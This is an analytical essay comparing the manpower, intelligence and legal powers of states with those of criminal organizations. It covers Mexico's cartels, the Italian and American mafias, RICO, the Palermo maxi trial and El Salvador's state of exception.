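The federal government had 466,045 posts in defense and security in 2026, according to El Economista's *Presupuestan 48% menos plazas en ramo de seguridad* (2026). The defense ministry had 318,917, the navy 91,550 and the security ministry 55,578. The 2027 budget proposal gives the defense ministry 334,112, the navy 91,563 and the security ministry 28,825, a total of 454,500. The article prints the total as 455,500, but its figure for the reduction, 11,545 posts, matches the lower total.

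The state has 466,045 posts to the cartels' 183,000 members, a lead of 2.5 to 1. Adding roughly 300,000 state and municipal police raises the lead to about 4 to 1. Both totals include people who never fight, such as army doctors and poppy growers.

The number of soldiers deployed on public security is harder to establish. In the summer of 2026, Mexican newspapers reported both a cut of about two-thirds and a rise of about half, because they started from different years. Vanguardia's *Baja Ejército despliegue; sube la Guardia Nacional* (2026) gives an average of 100,226 soldiers for 2023 and 2024. El Imparcial's *Sedena reduce 66% el despliegue de militares para seguridad pública* (2026) reports 66,066 fewer in 2025 than in 2024, which leaves about 34,000. A government report to the Senate counts 29,711 soldiers and air force members from late 2024 to May 2025 and 45,247 a year later, according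 to El Economista's *Despliegue del Ejército en seguridad sube 52.2% en 2026* (2026). The deployment therefore shrank by about two-thirds and has since partly recovered.

*Aumenta 58% el despliegue de soldados* (Flores, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure of 47,027 for the latest period, but the breakdown by state supports the lower figure of 45,247. The five states with the most soldiers have 22,871 between them, which El Economista reports as 50.5 percent of the total. That is correct for 45,247, but 22,871 would be 48.6 percent of 47,027.

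The true number could still be higher. The list of states shows 3,287 soldiers in Michoacán, but the same report mentions 11,336 in a special operation there and another 9,775 assigned to the northern border until January 2026. If the list omits both operations, the army had up to 66,000 people on public security for at least part of the period.

The National Guard, which has about 130,000 members, took on more of the federal work as the army withdrew. The Guard and the 45,000 soldiers total 175,000 people, or about one for each cartel member. With local police, the state has 475,000, or 2.6 for each cartel member.

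A fairer comparison would count only cartel gunmen and the time state forces spend on cartels, but no reliable figure exists for either. If a third of cartel members are gunmen, there are about 61,000 of them. If the Guard and local police spend a third of their time on cartels and the soldiers spend all of theirs, the state deploys the equivalent of 188,000 full-time people. The state would then outnumber the gunmen by about 3 to 1, close to its 3.7 to 1 advantage in money.

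The state can also move trained people quickly. In one year, it added 15,536 soldiers to public security, three-quarters as many people as the cartels recruited in 2025. The cartel recruits in the model can be as young as 15. But the army had to take these soldiers from other duties, and many went to one state, Sinaloa. Hernández (2026), in *Crece 52% el despliegue de fuerzas federales en un año*, found that Sinaloa's share of the deployment rose from one soldier in nine to one in four.

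### Weapons and training

The state is further ahead in heavy weapons than in people. Cartels have nothing like its aircraft, warships and armored units, but these are of limited use against gunmen who live among residents. The gap is narrower in close combat. Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn’t reduce drug flows or violence* (2026) describes research by the political scientist Gustavo Flores-Macías. After Mexico's army took a leading role against them in 2006, cartels that had preferred to avoid attention bought armored vehicles and military-grade weapons and formed private armies, according to this research. The Jalisco cartel shot down a military helicopter in 2015.

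The state also trained some of its opponents. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the Gulf Cartel recruited members of Mexico's special forces as an armed wing, which became the Zetas. Many had belonged to a contingent that trained with US Army Rangers, according to Small Wars Journal's *2006 or 2026?* (2026). Weber's point that officials must leave the state's equipment behind doesn't apply to skills, which soldiers keep when they leave.

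### Italy and the United States

Police far outnumber mafia members in Italy and the United States. The FBI has long estimated that Italy's mafias have about 25,000 members, while the country's three main national police forces have roughly 270,000 people. It estimates that the American Cosa Nostra has a little over 3,000 members and affiliates, compared with about 700,000 state and local police officers. These numbers are old and round, but American police would outnumber the mafia even if the figures were far off.

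| Comparison | State | Criminal organizations | State's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, federal posts and all members | 466,000 | 183,000 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Mexico, local police included | 766,000 | 183,000 | 4.2 to 1 |
| Mexico, soldiers deployed plus National Guard | 175,000 | 183,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Mexico, time spent on cartels and gunmen only | 188,000 | 61,000 | 3 to 1 |
| Italy, mafia members | 270,000 | 25,000 | 11 to 1 |
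| Italy, affiliates worldwide included | 270,000 | 275,000 | 1 to 1 |
| United States, Cosa Nostra | 700,000 | 3,000 | 230 to 1 |

Italy's lead depends heavily on who counts as a mafioso. The 25,000 are members in the strict sense, whereas the Mexican estimate includes casual workers. The FBI also counts about 250,000 affiliates worldwide, and including them would erase Italy's lead. The American ratio covers only the Cosa Nostra, but the United States also has several hundred thousand street gang members, who belong to thousands of groups that do not act together.

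The mafias' other weakness is that they replace members slowly. A cartel recruits the equivalent of 11 percent of its membership each year and asks little of its recruits. A mafia admits only men it trusts for life, so it cannot rebuild as quickly, and each arrest does more lasting damage.

### What happens when the state removes leaders

If the state cannot arrest enough members, it can try to arrest the most important ones. President Felipe Calderón, who took office in December 2006, made this a central part of Mexico's strategy. By the end of his term, he had about 45,000 troops fighting traffickers, roughly as many as the army has on public security now.

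Murders rose sharply, but governments send troops where violence is already growing, so the rise alone doesn't show that the policy caused it. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, got around this problem by studying close mayoral elections. Mayors appoint the local police chief, and mayors from Calderón's National Action Party (PAN) were more likely to ask for federal help. Chance largely decided the elections that the PAN won or lost by a few points, so the towns it barely lost show what would have happened without a PAN mayor. Dell compared 70 towns that the PAN narrowly won with 82 that it narrowly lost and found no significant differences between the two groups before the elections.

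Mexican towns where a PAN mayor took office had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings per 100,000 residents a year than towns where the party had narrowly lost. Traffickers killing each other accounted for over 85 percent of drug-related violence. Dell argues that crackdowns weakened whoever controlled a town and rivals then tried to take it. Some of the trade also moved elsewhere. In towns where Dell's model of smuggling routes predicted diverted traffic, the value of drugs seized rose by 18 percent, and the monthly chance of a drug-related killing rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent.

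Dell measured crackdowns in general. High-level arrests were about twice as common after narrow PAN wins, but were still rare. In *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015) directly studied the removal of cartel figures, recording 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants captured or killed between December 2006 and December 2010. They compared each affected municipality with a weighted average of places without a removal, choosing the weights to match its earlier murder trend.

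In the six months after a leader fell, killings of men aged 15 to 39, a proxy for drug-related killings, rose by 36.5 percent relative to the comparison. Killings among everyone else rose by 34 percent. After that, there was no significant difference in the municipality itself, but in neighboring ones, killings among the rest of the population were about 30 percent higher in the second half of the year. Removing a lieutenant had no detectable effect where it happened, and drug-related killings rose afterward only in neighboring places with an airport, port, rail hub or border crossing.

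Calderón and colleagues suggest several ways that removing a leader could increase violence: deputies fight over the succession, rivals attack while the group is weak, and local cells that no longer answer to anyone turn to kidnapping and extortion. The estimates for leaders come from only 18 removals, and the researchers could follow just eight of them for more than a year, so they cannot tell whether violence later falls below its old level.

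*Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (Lindo and Padilla-Romo, 2015) used the timing of captures and also linked them to more murders, mainly of working-age men. But according to a Cato Institute summary, the first major military operations did not themselves raise the murder rate. This qualifies Dell's result by suggesting that some crackdowns do less harm than others. The method of removal may matter too. The Mexico Violence Resource Project's review of the research reports that killing a leader leads to more violence than arresting one, and that removing mid-level figures may briefly reduce violence.

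Removing leaders also tends to split organizations. Mexico had 76 criminal groups in 2009 and has since had as many as 205, according to Small Wars Journal. The state outnumbers each fragment more heavily than it outnumbered the original cartel, but the drug trade usually continues. Good Authority cites research on Colombia, Mexico and Guatemala showing that after large groups broke up, trafficking either held steady or dipped and then recovered.

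The extra killing does little to shrink the cartels either. If drug-related killings rose by 36.5 percent across the whole country for six months, the cartels would lose about 1,300 more members than usual, or a fifth of their annual growth in membership.

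## Comparing what each side can find out

Before the police can arrest a cartel member, they have to learn who he is and where to find him. A cartel has an easier task, because police officers wear uniforms, judges work at known addresses, and governments publish the size of their forces. The state therefore needs much more information than its opponents do. Most of it comes from informants, former members, wiretaps, banks and foreign governments.

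### Informants

An informant secretly tells the police about a criminal organization while staying in or close to it. He may want money, a lighter sentence or a way out. Jorge Salcedo, head of security for Colombia's Cali cartel, wanted a way out. In 1995, he helped American agents find one of its leaders, Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela, and he later received about $1.7 million in rewards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The man who took down Cali*. The newspaper put the cartel's income at $7 billion a year, so the reward was less than one day's income even if that figure is ten times too high.

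Chris Feistl, one of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agents who worked with Salcedo, said in SpyCast's *The Flip That Broke the Cali Cartel* (2026) that their first meeting lasted three hours and produced more intelligence than his previous year in Cali.

The state can offer an informant things that a cartel cannot. Prosecutors can ask a judge for leniency, and the government can move his family to another country under new names and support them for years. A cartel's closest equivalent to an informant is an official who sells it information. The cartel can pay him well, but it has no lawful way to protect him if honest police catch him. Many officials accept that risk. In one raid, Feistl's team found a list of 2,800 people on the Cali cartel's payroll.

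An informant is useful only if officials act on the offer. In 1994, Salcedo called the CIA's main switchboard and offered to help locate the cartel's leaders. By his account, the officer who answered did not know where to direct the call. Salcedo reached American agents only the following summer, through a lawyer in Miami.

### What one defector can do

A defector breaks with the organization and testifies against it. The best-known is Tommaso Buscetta, a high-ranking member of the Sicilian Cosa Nostra. A rival faction from Corleone had killed two of his sons, his brother and several other relatives. After Brazil extradited him to Italy in 1984, he spent weeks explaining how the organization worked to the magistrate Giovanni Falcone.

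Until then, Italian courts had mostly treated mafia murders as separate crimes. Buscetta explained that the mafia families around Palermo sent representatives to a commission, which settled disputes and approved important killings. His account made existing police evidence more useful. A phone call between two apparent strangers could make sense once Falcone knew their families and ranks, and bosses became suspects in murders they had approved but not carried out. In September 1984, magistrates issued 366 arrest warrants, based largely on what Buscetta had told them.

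Other members followed, including Salvatore Contorno, who began to testify within months. His account supported Buscetta's, which mattered because judges are reluctant to convict on one criminal's word. Their testimony was central to the Palermo maxi trial, where 338 people were convicted, and it also helped American prosecutors convict members of a heroin network in New York. In 1992, Leonardo Messina's testimony led to more than 200 arrests.

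A simple formula describes this multiplying effect. If each arrested member has a probability p of talking, and each one who talks provides enough evidence for k more arrests, then each arrest leads on average to R = p × k further arrests. As long as R is below 1, N initial arrests grow to a total of N / (1 − R). If one member in 20 talks and each provides evidence against ten others, R is 0.5, and 366 arrests become 732. If one in 12 talks, R is 0.83, and the total is about 2,200. These values are only illustrative, but they show that a small change in members' willingness to talk can greatly change the number of arrests. Rewards for defectors, which Italy put into law in 1991, raise p, and murders of defectors' relatives lower it.

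The value of k depends on how the organization works. Members of a mafia know one another through initiation and kinship, so each can identify many others. On the panel in Georgetown Americas Institute's *Can Mexico's Drug Cartels be Defeated?* (2026), the researcher Falko Ernst described the Jalisco cartel as a franchise. Smaller groups pay it for protection and the use of its name but largely run themselves. A Jalisco boss who talked would probably expose fewer people than Buscetta did.

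Defectors cost more than informants because the state has to protect them and their families for years. At the end of 2024, Italy was protecting 707 former members of criminal organizations, 54 witnesses who had never belonged to one, and 2,329 relatives, according to the Ministero dell'Interno's *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione* (2025). The state gives them housing, a monthly allowance, medical care and lawyers, and it can give new names to those in the greatest danger. The former members testified in court or by video about 4,700 times that year, an average of between six and seven times each.

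Defectors can also lie. In 1985, an Italian court sentenced the television presenter Enzo Tortora to ten years in prison on the word of defectors from the Camorra, the mafia of the Naples area. An appeal court cleared him a year later. Courts have also made the opposite mistake of disbelieving a true confession. The Sicilian mafioso Leonardo Vitale confessed in 1973 and named many others, but the courts acquitted most of them and sent him to a psychiatric hospital. The mafia murdered him in 1984.

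Cartels gain less from an official who changes sides than states gain from a criminal who does. A government's structure is public, so a bought commander can mainly reveal plans, such as the timing of a raid, and these soon go out of date. By contrast, Buscetta's account of Cosa Nostra's structure remained useful for years.

### Wiretaps

To tap a phone in the United States, police and prosecutors have to show a judge evidence of a serious crime. The order lasts up to 30 days, and the judge can extend it. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 orders at an average cost of $92,963. At that average, the total would be about $161 million, or $29,000 for each of the 5,633 resulting arrests, but the true total is probably lower because police did not install every tap that judges approved. The orders led to about three arrests each on average, far fewer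 than the hundreds of warrants that followed Buscetta's testimony.

These figures omit foreign intelligence surveillance and recordings made with the consent of one person on the call, according to U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). Consensual recordings can be very useful. According to ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, one defendant recorded calls in the early 1990s in which Miguel Rodríguez admitted that he owned 12,000 kilograms of cocaine that agents had seized. Rodríguez then sent lawyers who persuaded the defendant to stop cooperating. Agents still broke a code that hid a list of phone numbers, which led them to the man who ran the cartel's American operations.

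Italy spends more. Its taps, including internet interception and hidden microphones, cost about €273 million in 2024, up from €177 million in 2020, according to the Ministero della Giustizia's *Relazione sullo stato delle spese di giustizia* (2025). That covers investigations of every kind of crime, yet it equals about 2.5 percent of Calderoni's estimate of mafia revenue. Spending in 2024 exceeded the budget by €20 million. The ministry explained that magistrates decide which taps they need and that it cannot interfere.

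A cartel can listen to phone calls too, but only while it has someone inside the phone company. If that person is arrested or loses his nerve, the cartel's access ends. The state can order every phone company in the country to cooperate, and it can keep doing so year after year.

Encryption weakens this advantage. American police encountered it in 525 of the wiretaps reported for 2025 and could not read the messages in 486 of them, or 28 percent of all orders. The number of orders fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025. Some of the recent fall occurred because the DEA cleared a backlog of cases in 2024, which inflated that year's count. Encryption may explain part of the longer decline, because police have little reason to request a tap they cannot read.

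### Banks and foreign governments

Banks must check who their customers are and report suspicious payments to a government office, which compares the reports and passes leads to investigators. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The firms bear most of the cost, so the system is cheap for the state, but there are so many reports that investigators can follow up only a small fraction of them.

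Financial records are most useful when investigators already have a suspect. In a six-year investigation of the Cali cartel, Colombian authorities traced 36,925 checks, totaling $500 million, from 90 bank accounts. But criminals can avoid the banks. Italy's anti-mafia agency found that mafias were turning to Chinese shadow banks, networks that move money outside the regulated system, according to Reuters' *Italy's mafia joining forces*. A cartel can bribe a bank clerk to find out which businesses are worth extorting, but it cannot make every bank in the country report to it.

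Foreign governments can provide intelligence that a state cannot collect itself. In February 2026, Mexican soldiers used American intelligence to find Nemesio Oseguera, the head of the Jalisco cartel, and fatally wounded him in a raid near Tapalpa. This help costs little money but makes the state that receives it less independent. *Sheinbaum's Real Test* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes an article in which David Mora of the International Crisis Group argues that American threats give President Claudia Sheinbaum political cover to act against corrupt allies. Mora also warns that unilateral American military action could destroy the cooperation that Mexico depends on.

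Criminal organizations also form alliances, but they have less reason to trust each other with secrets, and they often give information to the state to harm a rival. During the hunt for Pablo Escobar, head of the Medellín cartel, Colombia's police director told a meeting in April 1993 that a senior intelligence officer was in contact with a leader of Los Pepes. This vigilante group was attacking Escobar's associates and property, and using such a source made the police partners of men who committed murder. The account of the meeting comes from an American diplomatic cable published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

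### What criminal organizations find out

The Cali cartel shows how good criminal intelligence can be. In 1994, a raid uncovered a $1.5 million mainframe computer. According to Grey Dynamics' *Cali KGB*, it held Colombia's entire motor vehicle register and two years of the region's phone records, which the cartel had bought illegally. Technicians worked around the clock to trace calls to American officials. Feistl said that the cartel killed any informants it found and that contacts in the phone company let it tap more than 400 phones a month. Over a year, the tapped phones could outnumber the wiretap orders American courts issued in 2025.

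Most criminal intelligence is simpler. The Cali cartel recruited taxi drivers as informants, and Mexican cartels pay lookouts, often teenagers, to watch roads and barracks. At $140 a week, the lowest pay in the records from the Jalisco cartel, 100 lookouts cost about $730,000 a year. Lookouts are good value because 20 minutes' warning can be enough to empty a house. Bribed police can give days of warning.

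Technology has made it easier for criminals to identify informants. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) describes a 2018 case from the FBI's work on the prosecution of "El Chapo" Guzmán of the Sinaloa cartel. A person connected to the cartel told the FBI that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker identified an FBI official at the American embassy in Mexico City and worked out whom the official was meeting. According to the agent on the case, the cartel used this information to intimidate potential sources and cooperating witnesses and to kill some of them.

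The audit also criticized the FBI's response to the broader threat, which some FBI and CIA officials called "existential". A team of senior executives had summarized the bureau's weaknesses on a single page, although the FBI's counterintelligence division had already written a much more detailed review. The FBI answered that the page was only an outline. Advanced training remained optional and had few places.

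The Sinaloa case was a serious failure, but the state had so many sources that it could lose some and still convict Guzmán. More than a dozen cooperating witnesses testified at his trial, and a jury found him guilty in February 2019.

Cartels can also act on weaker evidence than the state, since they can kill on suspicion while a prosecutor needs proof. Feistl said that when a cartel suspected four or five people of spying, it would often kill them all to be safe. Such killings deter informants but also create new ones. Salcedo decided to leave the cartel after its chief enforcer forced him to watch the killing of four associates whom the bosses suspected of leaking. Buscetta, too, changed sides after Cosa Nostra killed members of his family.

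### Mexico's intelligence laws and the risk of leaks

In July 2025, Mexico passed laws that gave its security agencies much wider access to information. Its National Intelligence Center can now search government and company databases through a single platform, including records of vehicles, property and phone lines. The laws also link fingerprints and photographs to the identity number that every resident has. The government argues that investigators need to connect records that separate offices used to hold. Mora agrees that better intelligence and investigations are needed to dismantle the political and financial networks behind the cartels, which force alone has failed to do.

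Civil liberties groups object that officials could search the platform without a judge's approval and use it against innocent people. Mexico's record supports this concern. Its agencies bought the Israeli spyware Pegasus to fight serious crime, and in 2017 researchers found that someone had used it to target journalists and human rights lawyers.

Information held by the state could also reach the cartels. The Cali cartel could use the state's vehicle register instead of compiling its own. In 2011, the DEA shared information about leaders of the Zetas cartel with a Mexican federal police unit, and it leaked. The Zetas then killed dozens of people, possibly hundreds, in and around the town of Allende in revenge against the men they thought had betrayed them.

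The risk that someone sells data increases quickly with the number of people who have access. If each official has a 0.5 percent chance of selling data in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 22 percent with 50 officials and 92 percent with 500. A state with many corrupt officials could therefore lose more from a large database than it gains. It can reduce the risk by limiting access and recording who searches for what, provided that someone honest checks the records.

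### Signs that a state is losing this advantage

One warning sign is that witnesses stop coming forward. In Mexico, the national victim survey regularly finds that more than nine crimes in ten go unreported. Most of these crimes don't involve cartels, but police who don't hear about most ordinary crimes are unlikely to hear about extortion.

The evidence from Italy is mixed. In 2024, the state provisionally admitted 71 former mafia members to protection and ended it for 207. The fall in the number protected could mean that fewer people are willing to talk, or that old trials are over. In L'Indipendente's *Abbandonati dallo Stato dopo aver denunciato la mafia* (2026), witnesses who never belonged to a mafia complain that the state abandoned them after they testified and failed to credit their pension contributions. According to the interior ministry's report for 2024, few of the more than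 3,000 people under protection complain publicly. But even a few complaints can discourage potential witnesses, who judge the state's promises by how it treated earlier witnesses.

Another sign of a leak is a long run of raids on empty houses. One failure means little, but if good intelligence leads police to their target half the time, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in a thousand. Feistl's team spent almost a year on failed operations with local units before it brought in a vetted team from Bogotá. Even then, a July 1995 raid on the right apartment failed. A police captain working with the raiding party kept the cartel informed, and a prosecutor stopped the search. The captain then drove Rodríguez away in the trunk of his car. Four weeks later, another team from outside the city caught Rodríguez before he could reach his hiding place.

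## Legal powers and what they achieved

After police catch a cartel leader, the state still has to convict him and stop him from running his business from prison. Whether it succeeds depends on its laws and courts, and sometimes on another country's. Colombia imprisoned Miguel Rodríguez after his capture in 1995, but American prosecutors accused him of continuing to traffic cocaine from prison. Colombia extradited him to the United States in 2005, and a year later a judge in Miami sentenced him to 30 years.

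### Powers that only a state has

Criminal organizations have crude versions of most police powers. They kidnap people, take their property and force them to talk. But a cartel has to hide its captives, because anyone who frees them is doing nothing wrong. A government can hold a prisoner for decades at a known address, since courts, neighbors and foreign governments accept its right to.

A state can also compel testimony. An American witness may refuse to answer questions that could incriminate him. Since 1970, prosecutors have been able to overcome that refusal by giving him immunity, which bars them from using his answers, or anything they learn from them, against him. If he still refuses, a judge can jail him for up to 18 months.

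Jail is a weak threat to someone who expects his own organization to kill him for talking, so the same 1970 law authorized the Witness Security Program. *Busting the Mob* (Jacobs, Panarella and Worthington, 1994) describes how US marshals guard witnesses before, during and after a trial and resettle them once they leave prison.

Prosecutors can also offer a shorter sentence to members who talk. A mafia member who faces an 80 percent chance of conviction and a 40-year term can expect about 32 years in prison. An offer of five years and a new name is attractive to him, even with some risk that the mafia will find him. If he faced only a 20 percent chance of a five-year term, he could expect one year and would do better to stay silent. Long sentences and frequent convictions therefore increase the share of arrested members who talk, as long as members trust the state to keep its promises.

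### What prosecutors must prove under RICO

Before 1970, American prosecutors usually tried mafia members for one crime at a time, which made it hard to reach a boss who only gave orders. The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) let them charge people for running a criminal organization. An archived manual page, the U.S. Department of Justice's *RICO Charges*, lists five things that the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt:

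1. An enterprise existed.
2. It affected commerce between states.
3. The defendant worked for it or was associated with it.
4. The defendant engaged in a pattern of racketeering activity.
5. The defendant took part in running the enterprise through that pattern, by committing at least two of the acts named in the indictment.

An enterprise can be a company, a union or any group of people who act together. In 1981, the Supreme Court ruled that it can also be a wholly criminal group, which allowed prosecutors to treat a mafia family as an enterprise.

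Racketeering activity means any crime on a long list that includes murder, extortion, bribery, drug dealing and fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service's *RICO* (2025), prosecutors do not need an earlier conviction for any of these crimes. A pattern requires at least two related crimes within ten years of each other, and the crimes must either stretch over a substantial period or threaten to continue. Without a threat of continuing crime, courts have been reluctant to accept a period of less than a year as substantial.

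Each RICO count carries up to 20 years in prison, or life if one of the underlying crimes carries a life sentence. Conspiracy to violate the act is a separate crime. A person can be guilty of it without committing any of the listed crimes himself, if he agreed to help an enterprise that would commit them. The government can also take a convicted defendant's stake in the enterprise and any property he acquired through the crimes.

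RICO also changed what juries hear. Because prosecutors have to prove that the enterprise existed, they can present its history and ranks, and they can try a loan shark and a murderer together if both worked for the same family. Critics complained that jurors who hear so many accusations find it hard not to conclude that a defendant is guilty of something. Jacobs and his coauthors report this complaint and thought guilt by association was a real danger in the largest trials.

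### The Commission trial

The best-known use of RICO was against the Commission, a council of bosses that settled disputes between American mafia families and was the only body that could order a boss's murder. The Mob Museum's *The bosses of the Mafia Commission were indicted 40 years ago* describes a five-year investigation that used 171 court-approved wiretaps and more than 200 federal agents. Prosecutors announced the indictment in February 1985. The Gambino boss, Paul Castellano, was among the accused, but gunmen sent by his rival John Gotti killed him before the trial began.

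In November 1986, a jury convicted all eight remaining defendants, including the heads of three of New York's five families. The bosses each received 100 years in prison, although much of the case concerned kickbacks from concrete contractors, a crime that would once have brought a modest sentence.

One appeal tested the definition of a pattern. In July 1979, Anthony Indelicato and other gunmen shot Carmine Galante, the head of the Bonanno family, and two of his associates at a Brooklyn restaurant. Indelicato argued that the three murders were a single episode, not a pattern. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1989), the appeals court disagreed. It found that the murders were related because they all served to change the family's leadership, and that they carried a threat of further crime because the Commission that ordered them was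 a permanent criminal body.

Indelicato had more success with his argument about timing. The government had five years to bring charges, and he had committed no listed crime in the five years before the indictment that named him. The court therefore reversed his conviction for racketeering, which removed one of his two 20-year terms. But it upheld his conviction for conspiracy, because a conspiracy lasts until its members achieve or abandon its purpose. The Commission had approved his promotion in 1981, and he was still associating with it in 1984. One judge would have reversed this conviction too, because he saw too little evidence that the Commission was behind the murders.

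### Why the American mafia declined

In 1988, the FBI's director told the Senate that courts had convicted 19 mafia bosses, 13 underbosses and 43 crew chiefs since 1981. Jacobs and his coauthors list 23 bosses convicted by 1992, from New York to Los Angeles.

Before the 1980s, only one member, Joseph Valachi, had publicly broken the mafia's code of silence. Facing decades in prison, others now did the same. The most damaging witness was Salvatore Gravano, the second-in-command of the Gambino family, who admitted to 19 murders and received a five-year sentence. His boss, John Gotti, had defeated three earlier prosecutions, but a jury convicted him in 1992 after hearing Gravano's testimony and secret recordings of Gotti, and he died in prison.

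The government also used RICO in civil suits, which require less proof than criminal trials and can change how an organization works. In 1982, prosecutors sued Local 560, a New Jersey branch of the Teamsters union that the Genovese family had dominated since the 1950s. The court appointed a trustee to run the branch until it could hold fair elections. By 1994, such trusteeships had produced mixed results because the old leaders fought them in court for years. Other cases targeted the families' income more directly. In a plea bargain with Manhattan prosecutors, the Gambino brothers paid $12 million and promised to sell much of their garment-trucking business.

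Social change helped law enforcement. The University of Chicago's *Beyond Goodfellas and The Godfather* (2020) summarizes a later article in which Jacobs points out that the old Italian American neighborhoods shrank as their residents assimilated. This left the families fewer young men to recruit. These changes were too gradual to explain why so many bosses went to prison within about a decade. James Finckenauer of the National Institute of Justice wrote in *La Cosa Nostra in the United States* that law enforcement had severely crippled the organization. It still exists but has far less power.

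The campaign also came late. J. Edgar Hoover's FBI denied until well into the 1960s that an American mafia existed. Prosecutors then made little use of RICO in its first decade, which shows that a state can hold a decisive legal advantage for years and barely use it.

### Italy's crime of mafia membership

In September 1982, Italy made mafia membership itself a crime. Pio La Torre, a member of parliament, had proposed such a law, and the mafia killed him that April. Parliament passed the law ten days after the mafia killed Carlo Alberto dalla Chiesa, the general the government had sent to Palermo to fight it.

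Article 416-bis of Italy's criminal code applies to groups of three or more people who use the group's power to intimidate, and the fear and silence that result, to commit crimes, control businesses or public contracts, or gain other unjust advantages. RICO usually requires prosecutors to connect each defendant to particular crimes, but Article 416-bis does not. The sentence is now 10 to 15 years for an ordinary member of an unarmed group, and longer for leaders and members of armed groups.

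The 1982 law also allowed courts to confiscate property without a criminal conviction. Prosecutors must first present evidence that the owner belongs to a mafia and that his wealth is out of proportion to his lawful income. He then has to show where the wealth came from. If an owner declared €20,000 a year for ten years and bought buildings worth €1.5 million, he would have to account for at least €1.3 million. Since 1996, the state has been able to give confiscated buildings to towns and charities.

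Confiscation without a conviction reaches assets that a criminal trial might miss, but it puts much of the burden of proof on the owner. An honest person with poor records, or a suspect's relative who holds assets in his own name, can lose property without committing a crime.

### The maxi trial and the murders of 1992

Article 416-bis was the legal basis for the Palermo maxi trial, which opened in February 1986 in a fortified courtroom beside the city's prison. About 475 people were tried. In December 1987, the court convicted 338 of them, sentencing 19 to life and the others to a total of 2,665 years. It acquitted 114.

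The verdicts then went through two appeals. In 1990, an appeals court shortened many sentences and rejected part of Buscetta's claim that the bosses on the mafia's commission were jointly responsible for major murders. On January 30, 1992, Italy's highest criminal court restored the principle of joint responsibility and made most of the convictions final. For decades, mafia bosses had expected higher courts to overturn lower courts' convictions.

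Cosa Nostra responded by murdering the people it held responsible. In March, it killed Salvo Lima, a politician it blamed for failing to protect it. In May, a bomb under a motorway killed Giovanni Falcone, his wife and three of his guards. In July, a car bomb killed Falcone's colleague Paolo Borsellino and five guards.

Parliament was already debating a stricter prison regime before Borsellino's death, and approved it within weeks of his death. Article 41-bis of the prison law now lets the justice minister isolate mafia prisoners to stop them from giving orders. They normally get one recorded family visit a month, behind glass, and spend at most two hours a day out of their cells with no more than three others. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted the regime in general but found violations in some cases, including the continued isolation of the dying boss Bernardo Provenzano.

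The state also offered defectors more. Under a 1991 law, a useful witness can have his sentence cut by a third to a half, and a life term becomes 12 to 20 years. By 1996, Italy was protecting more than 1,000 former mafia members. One defector it rewarded was Giovanni Brusca, who had set off the bomb that killed Falcone and ordered the murder of another defector's young son. He left prison in 2021 after 25 years, which angered many victims' families.

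Italy recorded about 700 mafia killings in 1991 and fewer than 30 in 2019. This comparison overstates what the laws achieved, because 1991 was the peak and a long war between 'Ndrangheta clans ended that year. Under Provenzano, Cosa Nostra also avoided murders that attracted attention, after its bombs in Florence, Milan and Rome had killed ten people in 1993. Calderoni's estimate of nearly €11 billion a year in mafia income around 2010 suggests that the mafias kept earning money while killing far fewer people.

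### El Salvador's state of exception

El Salvador gave its police far more freedom after gangs killed 87 people between March 25 and 27, 2022. Congress approved a state of exception, which it has extended every month since. Police can arrest people without a warrant and hold them for 15 days, instead of three, before they see a judge. The decree also suspended the right to a lawyer during that period. Congress raised the sentence for gang membership to between 20 and 30 years and later allowed trials of hundreds of defendants at once.

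By October 2026, police in El Salvador had detained 93,000 people, or about 1.5 percent of the population. The attorney general reported just over 10,500 convictions and 244 acquittals, according to *El Salvador mantiene sin juicio al 90% de detenidos* in the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación. President Nayib Bukele has acknowledged about 8,000 releases, which officials describe as a margin of error. The legal aid group Socorro Jurídico believes that a third of the detainees are innocent, which would be about 31,000 people.

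CR Hoy's *Denuncian más de 450 muertes en cárceles de El Salvador* (2026) reports that the human rights group Cristosal told a hearing in October 2026 that it had documented at least 454 deaths in custody. Cristosal found signs of violence in 87 cases and no gang ties in 78 percent of them. Socorro Jurídico had counted 582 deaths by then and 584 a week later, according to Diario Co Latino's *Ingrid Escobar denuncia "deriva autoritaria" y aumento a 584 muertes en cárceles* (2026). The government sent nobody to the hearing. *Amnistía Internacional denuncia crímenes de lesa humanidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (Mateos, 2026) reports that a group of UN experts and Amnesty International have both concluded that the state committed crimes against humanity.

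### How much of the fall in murders was due to the crackdown

Official figures show a huge fall in murders, but much of it happened before the state of exception.

| Year | Murders per 100,000 people | Relations between government and gangs |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | about 70 | No truce |
| 2013 | about 40 | Truce with government support |
| 2015 | about 105 | Truce over, heavy fighting |
| 2019 | about 38 | Bukele takes office in June |
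| 2021 | about 18 | Reported secret deal |
| 2022 | about 8 | State of exception from March |
| 2024 | about 2 | Mass imprisonment |

Between 2015 and 2024, El Salvador's homicide rate fell by about 103 per 100,000 people, and 87 of that drop came before 2022. Bukele's government credited its policing plan for the fall after 2019. In 2020, the International Crisis Group found that murders had fallen about as much in towns outside the plan as in those it covered, and suggested that the gangs had chosen to kill less.

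There is strong evidence that Bukele's government made a deal with gang leaders. In 2020, the Salvadoran news site El Faro published prison records of meetings between officials and leaders of the MS-13 gang. In December 2021, the US Treasury sanctioned two of those officials and accused the government of giving gang leaders money and prison privileges in return for political support and fewer murders. Bukele denied it. El Faro later published recordings in which one of the officials linked the killings of March 2022 to the collapse of the deal.

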